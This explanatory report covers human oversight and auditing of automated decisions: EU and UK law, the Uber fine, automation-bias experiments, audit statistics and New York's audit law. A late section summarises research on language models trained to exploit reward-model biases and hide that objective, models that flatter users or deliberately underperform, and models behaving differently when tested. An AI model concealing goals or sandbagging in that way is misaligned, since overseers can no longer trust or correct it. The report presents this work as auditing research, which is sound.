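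In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warn companies against inventing human involvement to escape the ban. A reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If an officer signs every refusal after a glance at "380, refuse", the refusals still have to go through her, but she probably doesn't count as a reviewer under the guidelines.

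In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA gave her a general outline, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low.

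The test therefore depends on how much the score influences the outcome, not just on whether a bank employee signed the decision. The Court did not say how much influence is enough. SCHUFA could reasonably argue that its score was only advice if bank staff approved a fifth of the applicants with low scores, but not if they approved one in two hundred.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now states the test explicitly. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. But British law restricts these decisions less than EU law does. Companies may take most of them without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions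 that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply whether or not a person takes the final decision. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For Annex III systems, these duties start in December 2027.

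Neither article sets a minimum for how many mistakes reviewers should catch. A deployer could train its staff, give them an override button and warn them about automation bias without measuring whether they catch mistakes.

### Uber's driver suspensions

The largest fine so far for breaking Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to Uber's app. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

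The authority found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while suspended. The authority concluded that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It fined the company 824,990,000 euros. According to the Board, Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

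Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports that the decision dates from 17 August 2026 and that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The software had suspended some drivers on suspicion of taking detours to raise the fare, and others on suspicion of accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief. It also said it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings.

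Uber's two objections need different evidence. Whether a brief suspension affects a driver "significantly" is a legal question that may depend on how long it lasted and how much income the driver lost. Uber could answer the factual question of whether anyone reviewed the permanent deactivations by producing records of who looked at each case, for how long, what they saw and how often they disagreed with the software.

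Naming a reviewer in the file might not be enough to show meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about other drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

### Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus

The ban has been under discussion since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in the same reform package that delayed the AI Act. The proposal would have reworded Article 22 from a ban with three exceptions to a permission that applies in those three cases. It would also have clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the decision. Lenders would have gained most from this clarification, because they would no longer have had to explain why their staff couldn't make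 the decision.

The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Datenschutz-Reform* that member states' first draft position deleted the change and kept the ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants the whole reform rejected, welcomed the deletion in *The Digital Omnibus* in March 2026.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among the position's main changes to the GDPR, so the ban has probably survived. But a summary can leave things out, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. The adopted text, which noyb's *AI* links to as document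 ST 14756/26, would settle the point. Either way, the current Article 22 still applies. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027, according to *Automated Recruitment*, an article by Privacy Track, which sells compliance software. National authorities can choose whether to join and have not yet agreed on a common method. Privacy Track advises employers to collect evidence of what reviewers do, including how often they depart from the recommendation and how long they spend on each case. It also points out that software can determine the outcome without rejecting anyone, for example by hiding low-ranked candidates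 from the recruiter's default view. Even a recruiter who carefully reviews everyone on her screen may then never see the candidates who needed a review.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for overseeing a system effectively. The overseer needs the causal power to change the system's behavior or its effects, access to the relevant information, and enough self-control to decide for themselves, which exhaustion or pressure from a manager can take away. Their intentions must also fit the role.

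| Condition | How the lender could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The officer can add a comment, but the letter goes out anyway |
| Access to information | Her screen shows the score but not the register extract |
| Freedom to decide | She must clear 60 cases an hour and justify every override to her manager |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on keeping loan defaults low |

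The British exams regulator Ofqual failed on the first condition in 2020, when it used an algorithm to adjust grades during the pandemic. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS also describes failures of the third condition. Operators may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to contradict a system that handles specialised data. If a credit officer approves someone the software would have refused and the loan goes bad, the loss can be traced to her, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant usually goes away and nobody at the lender learns of the mistake.

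### Overrides on paper in Poland

In Poland's system for profiling jobseekers, staff had the formal power to intervene but little reason or opportunity to use it. From 2014, labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on registration data and answers to a questionnaire. A person's group determined which kinds of help the office could offer, and people in the third group were eligible for the least.

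Clerks could change the result when Poland profiled unemployed people, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the foundation's researchers Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling the following year.

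A low override rate doesn't prove neglect, because staff have little to override if the software is nearly always right. At the lender, however, the known error rate means that 1,800 of the 30,000 refusals are wrong. If credit officers changed 0.58% of the refusals, they would make 174 changes. Even if every change were correct, 1,626 wrong refusals would stand.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

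The Polish figure shows how often clerks disagreed with the software, but not how often they should have. Experiments can measure this, because researchers decide in advance which recommendations are wrong.

In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS also cites, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for ten practice images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did much better with wrong suggestions, but still assessed only 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

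Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the original advice, and the other half received advice with errors inserted for three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did not affect accuracy on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

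In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern. The puzzles had no consequences for anyone else, so the result may not fully apply to professionals who make decisions about people.

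Two other studies are closer to the lender's situation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people did too in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they considered them low-quality or unimportant.

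The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI support. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who used the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still affected their decisions.

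In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They therefore did not meet the fourth condition, and giving them an override button cannot fix that. Their answers also suggest that the lender would do more for equal treatment by correcting its formula than by asking officers to compensate for the formula's flaws.

An earlier, broader review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

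Their most useful result is that adding AI improved the outcome when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people made the outcome worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people recognised bird species 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 69%. People seem to need some skill at the task before they can tell when to overrule the AI.

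The lender can partly apply this to its own staff. A loan officer is unlikely to predict repayment better than a formula tested on thousands of loans, but unlike the formula, she can see from a bank letter that an applicant has repaid a debt. She will probably make decisions worse if she reviews how the formula weighs income against debts, so it is more useful for her to check the data against documents.

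Workers at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the call and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't match that information.

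### Do explanations help reviewers?

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they can see why the software recommended something. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray the AI had relied on recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

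Showing people how a model works can make them less alert to its mistakes. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's simple formula and its weights, while others saw only its prediction. People who saw the formula could predict the model's output better, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overwhelmed them. Showing the lender's formula on every officer's screen might therefore help officers explain refusals but make it harder for them to find the wrong ones.

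Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) plausibly argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether an explanation works depends on how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In their maze experiments, an explanation reduced blind acceptance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. An explanation that is as hard to check as the task is to do helps little.

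For the lender, a page of reasoning from a language model is therefore a poor aid to review. A screen that shows "debt ratio 40%, includes a loan of 9,000 euros, register extract of 28 February" beside the applicant's letter from the bank is much better, because the officer can find the contradiction in a few seconds.

### Asking permission too often

AI agents create a similar problem for their users, since many agents ask for approval before they run a command or edit a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests. The figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, but Anthropic acknowledges that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so much.

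Anthropic responded by letting a classifier approve routine actions and block dangerous ones. In the company's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions that exceeded an agent's instructions. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 examples. Anthropic has not published a comparable miss rate for users, so it is unclear whether the classifier does better than they do.

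Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In effect, they had moved from approving actions beforehand to intervening while the agent worked. This may be sensible for a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but it is riskier when the agent sends refusal letters, which applicants cannot undo.

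### The lender's reviewers in numbers

Suppose credit officers review all 30,000 refusals. They recognise and reverse 30% of the 1,800 wrong ones, but they also reverse 2% of the 28,200 that were right.

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,800 | 28,200 | 30,000 |
| Officers reverse | 540 | 564 | 1,104 |
| Refusal stands | 1,260 | 27,636 | 28,896 |

The officers make 540 good overrides and 564 bad ones, and leave 1,260 errors in place. The lender started with 1,800 wrong decisions and ends up with 1,824, made up of 1,260 wrong refusals and 564 wrong approvals. As with a filter's false alarms, a small error rate on the far more common cases cancels out the gains. In general, if w is the share of refusals that are wrong, h the share of those that officers catch, and b the share of right refusals that they reverse, good overrides outnumber bad ones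 only if

h × w > b × (1 − w)

With w at 6% and h at 30%, b has to stay below about 1.9%.

Counting decisions this way treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although they affect different people. The 540 applicants get loans they should have had from the start. The lender bears most of the risk of the 564 wrong approvals, though some of those borrowers may also have debts they can't repay. The lender may reasonably accept the exchange, but it shouldn't describe the result as fewer errors.

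Bad overrides may also be unfair. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk level and a recommendation for each defendant. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white ones. If the lender's officers are similarly more lenient with some groups of applicants than with others, their review could introduce a bias that the formula didn't have.

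At ten minutes a case, the officers need 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three full-time employees and more than nine hours for each wrong refusal they correct. At thirty seconds a case they need only 250 hours, but nobody can compare a payslip with a register extract in thirty seconds. If they caught 3% of the wrong refusals at that speed, they would find 54 and miss 1,746.

The lender could say of both arrangements that a trained credit officer reviews every refusal and has authority to override it. Half the overrides in the ten-minute version are wrong, but a regulator could mistake its override rate of 3.7%, more than six times the Polish rate, for evidence of independent judgement.

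### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban solely automated decisions, some require that staff can override the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, an assumption the research doesn't support.

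Green also argues that these policies can do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt software that is too inaccurate or unfair to use, because officials can say that a person will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who didn't intervene, even though she neither chose nor designed the system and often can't change it.

He proposes to put the burden on the institution instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for the decision in question. If it intends to rely on human oversight, it would have to present evidence that people can do what it expects of them. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

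Green may underrate reviewers, even if his evidence is right. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores, and the lender's officers correct 540 refusals that would otherwise stand. A reviewer is also sometimes the only person in the process who can listen to an applicant. Institutional approval has weaknesses too, because an agency can produce a persuasive study before launch and then cut the time per case once the system is running. Removing people is not an answer either, as Australia found with Robodebt, a scheme whose automated calculations produced incorrect welfare debts.

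Green's argument succeeds if agencies rely on reviewers without evidence that they work, even if reviewers do catch some errors. He is clearly right that agencies do this. A lender that claims its officers protect applicants should know what share of the errors they catch.

### Designs that catch more

A lender can measure its officers' catch rate by planting known errors in their work. Airports test their screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage, and the screener learns afterwards whether she spotted them. The lender could mix 300 test files with known mistakes into a year's work, making sure none leads to a real letter. If officers catch 90 of them, their catch rate is about 30%, plus or minus about five percentage points.

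Seeding can also keep people alert, because they overlook things that rarely occur. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Laboratory figures should be treated with care for the same reason. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, but only 6% of the lender's refusals are, so the officers may find errors even harder to notice. But seeding only tests for mistakes that somebody has thought of. If the lender plants outdated debts and never a misread payslip, it won't learn whether officers notice misread payslips.

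A lender can also make the officer judge the case before she sees the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People blindly accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. But they disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy demanding thinking. A lender that introduces such a rule should expect complaints from staff and somewhat slower decisions.

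It should also make disagreement as easy as agreement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task checking an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. The lender's software would have the same fault if confirming a refusal took one click and reversing it took a six-field form. The software could instead let an officer mark a case as doubtful with one click and leave the investigation to a colleague.

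The largest gains probably come from choosing which cases people look at. The EDPS wants systems to recognise cases they can't handle and pass them to a person, for example when someone's income records conflict with the income she declared. Suppose the lender's software compares the register with applicants' bank statements and finds a contradiction in 5,000 of the 30,000 refusals, among them 1,400 of the 1,800 wrong ones. Officers spend 20 minutes on each, with the contradiction displayed on the screen. If they now catch 70% of the wrong refusals and still reverse 2% of the right ones, the result looks like this:

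| | Review everything for 10 minutes | Review contradictions for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours | 5,000 | About 1,670 |
| Good overrides | 540 | 980 |
| Bad overrides | 564 | 72 |
| Wrong refusals left | 1,260 | 820 |

The officers correct almost twice as many refusals in a third of the time. Of the 820 they leave uncorrected, 400 are among the 25,000 cases that no one opens. The decisions in those 25,000 cases are solely automated, so the lender would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 and would have to tell those applicants that no person had looked at their case.

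## What auditors need to see and how they test

About 400 of the 25,000 refusals that no officer opens are wrong, but the lender can't know this unless someone checks a sample of them. Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a predefined standard. A company's own staff can do one, but outsiders find internal audits less credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

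### One audit from claim to follow-up

Suppose the lender claims that at most 1% of these unopened refusals rest on faulty data. An outside auditor could test the claim in seven steps:

1. She makes the claim precise. She decides to count only errors that changed the outcome, because a misspelt street name harms nobody.
2. She settles the standard. The figure of 1% is the lender's own target, so she asks whether the regulator expects a lower one.
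3. She arranges access to the complete list of refusals, the case files and the register extracts, and gets permission to ask banks for confirmation. The lender's files alone can't show that the register was wrong.
4. She draws a random sample from the list herself. If the lender picked the files, it could leave out the worst ones.
5. She compares each recorded value with its source, and recomputes the score wherever she finds an error.
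6. She reports how many refusals should have been approvals, the margin of error, how she drew the sample and what she couldn't check.
7. She comes back after an agreed period and tests a new sample. By then the lender should have reopened the wrong refusals, traced their cause and looked for other applicants with the same problem.

Her conclusion depends on the sample size. The true share of wrong refusals is 1.6%, so a sample of 500 would contain about eight. But if the true share were 1%, about 13% of such samples would still contain eight or more, and the lender could attribute the result to chance. In a sample of 2,000 she would find about 32. If the true share were 1%, fewer than one in a hundred samples of that size would contain 32 or more, so she could reject the lender's claim. At 20 minutes a file, the larger sample would take her about 670 hours.

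A clean result also needs careful wording. Suppose she checks only 300 files and finds no errors. If 1% of the refusals were wrong, she would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none. The true error rate may therefore be as high as 1%, or 250 wrong refusals. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n files rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n. To rule out a fault that affects one case in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean files, more than the lender has.

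### Two groups and an impact ratio

An audit for discrimination compares how a system treats different groups. Suppose 80,000 of the lender's applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 20,000 to a minority, and the lender approves 74% of the majority and 54% of the minority. The impact ratio is a group's approval rate divided by the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = 54% / 74% ≈ 0.73

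Under the four-fifths rule, American agencies that enforce employment law generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). It was made for hiring, but the arithmetic works equally well for loans.

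An auditor who sees only a sample has to ask whether the gap could be chance. With n applicants from each group,

z = (0.74 − 0.54) / √(0.74 × 0.26 / n + 0.54 × 0.46 / n)

With 30 applicants per group, z is about 1.65. Auditors usually want at least 1.96, which chance alone would reach one time in twenty, so this gap is not statistically significant. The true impact ratio could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 1.08, so the auditor can neither accuse nor clear the lender. With 1,000 per group, z is about 9.5 and the ratio lies between about 0.68 and 0.78, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

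Small samples also let a company choose the result that makes it look best. Suppose an auditor looks at 100 of a lender's applicants from each group every quarter. If the true ratio is 0.73, about one quarter in five will still show a passing ratio of 0.8 or higher by chance. If the lender may publish the best of four quarters, it has about a 59% chance of passing. Gerchick and colleagues describe a similar risk as "discrimination-hacking".

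The ratio can look good even when refusal rates are very unequal. If the lender approved 94% of majority applicants and 84% of minority applicants, the ratio would be 0.89, but the lender would refuse minority applicants 2.7 times as often.

The auditor cannot tell what caused the gap from a ratio of 0.73 either. Minority applicants might have lower incomes on average, or the postcode deduction might be responsible. To test the postcode deduction, the auditor can recompute every score without it. If the minority's approval rate rose to 66% and the majority's stayed at 74%, the deduction would account for 12 of the 20 percentage points in the gap.

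Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if they apply different standards. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. An auditor should therefore choose a standard before seeing the results and explain the choice.

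### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box and white-box access with "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model, including documentation, source code, training data, details of how people use the system and the developer's own test results. Verma and colleagues add interviews with the people involved.

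At the lender, each kind of access would answer different questions.

| Question | Black-box access | White-box access | Documents, data and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does moving an applicant across the road change the result? | Yes, with paired test applications | Yes, if the model is simple enough to read | Often, by comparing past applicants with similar finances |
| Do refusals rest on wrong data? | No | No | Yes, with confirmation from banks or employers |
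| Is the version under test the one that decides real cases? | No | No | Yes, if the lender logs versions |
| Does the model react to something nobody thought to test? | Only if a broad search happens to find it | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the training data contain a clue |
| Why is the threshold 410? | No | No | Yes |

The table suggests that most of the lender's problems arise outside the model. White-box access would not help an auditor find any of the 1,800 refusals caused by faulty data.

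Casper and colleagues are more concerned with large AI models, where the case for looking inside is stronger. An auditor who sends queries can find failures but can't prove there are none, however many queries they send. White-box access can sometimes provide better evidence. For instance, if nobody could work out an applicant's religion from the model's internal activity, the model would be unlikely to treat applicants differently because of it. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are still imperfect. They also point out that black-box access prevents an auditor from testing a filter separately from the model behind it.

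In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited. They consider the results faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the version used for real applicants, with the same filters and instructions. Systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) call a central challenge for automated audits.

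Querying a small model can be enough to find its flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some made predictions that jumped implausibly at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times through a tool that returned only predictions, without being told that anyone had planted a flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

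Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, while 15% of all 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A simple script written to look for these three types of flaw found all 24. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two of the models, but this barely improved the accuracy of its descriptions of them.

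The lender's formula is more like these models than like a chatbot, so an authority with black-box access could probably find the postcode deduction quickly. It would still have to check each reported problem before accusing the lender. Liu and Yang chose the kinds of flaw, so 69 out of 72 is not an estimate of how many unknown faults such an audit would find.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

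Auditors with black-box access did worse in the best-known audit of a language model with a planted flaw. Dario Amodei cited the experiment in his argument for interpretability. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

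Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not discover the objective.

Access therefore seems to have decided the outcome, though four teams are too few for a firm conclusion. It is also unclear which kind of access mattered, because the three teams had both the internals and the data. Training data that describe the hidden objective make the search much easier, and a real developer's data may contain nothing so explicit.

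Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues report that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. These were the kinds of tools that had helped the human teams, so access to them alone was not enough.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with a model that anyone can download. Making the original model write the user's next message instead of its own had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour had done so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the new model once it had learned to conceal its objective. But the researchers did find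 a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it exploited the biases. They didn't run a new auditing game, so nobody knows whether a team of auditors would have noticed or understood this pattern.

A larger experiment makes the case for white-box access look weaker. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

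| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many varied openings for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a vector that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped with some models and made the investigator worse on others. The honesty vector often made models report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. Another tool, which lists concepts active inside a model, raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but generating varied prompts detected it in 15 of 16.

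These results measure how well one AI investigator used certain tools, and a more capable one might get more out of white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a different game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. To use the best black-box tool, the investigator had to bypass the usual chat format and make the model continue raw text. A lender that rents a model may not be able to do that unless the provider allows it.

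### What New York's audit law produced

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an annual independent audit of certain automated tools they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability.

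Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's discretion, for instance because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers judge this themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one might owe an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is outside its scope.

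Employers also have a reason not to publish. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year on one reading of the law, while a published audit with a poor impact ratio could help a candidate win a much larger discrimination case. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't ban a tool that fails the four-fifths test, though other discrimination laws still apply. Of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have withheld them or decided that the law didn't apply to them, so this figure is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

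Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared in them. The city kept no central collection of the reports, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

The audits they did find had several weaknesses. For tools that score candidates, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. At the lender, 52% of the majority and 42% of the minority might score above the median, which gives a passing ratio of 0.81. At the lender's threshold of 410, the ratio is 0.73, so an audit based on the median would be correct but would not measure the lender's actual decisions.

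Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose a lender approved 74% of the 1,000 majority applicants in an audit and 60% of the 1,000 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.81. If the lender also refused another 100 minority applicants who had left the ethnicity question blank, the true ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that many published audits that appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule might not if they included people with missing data.

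The New York State Comptroller audited the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. This is to be expected because the department relies on complaints, and candidates may not know about software that their employer hasn't mentioned.

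The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. Experience with Local Law 144 still shows only that a law can create a market for audits. The law let employers decide whether they needed an audit and attached no consequence to a bad result. Requiring every employer above a certain size to declare which tools it uses would at least let outsiders tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law.

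### What European authorities can demand

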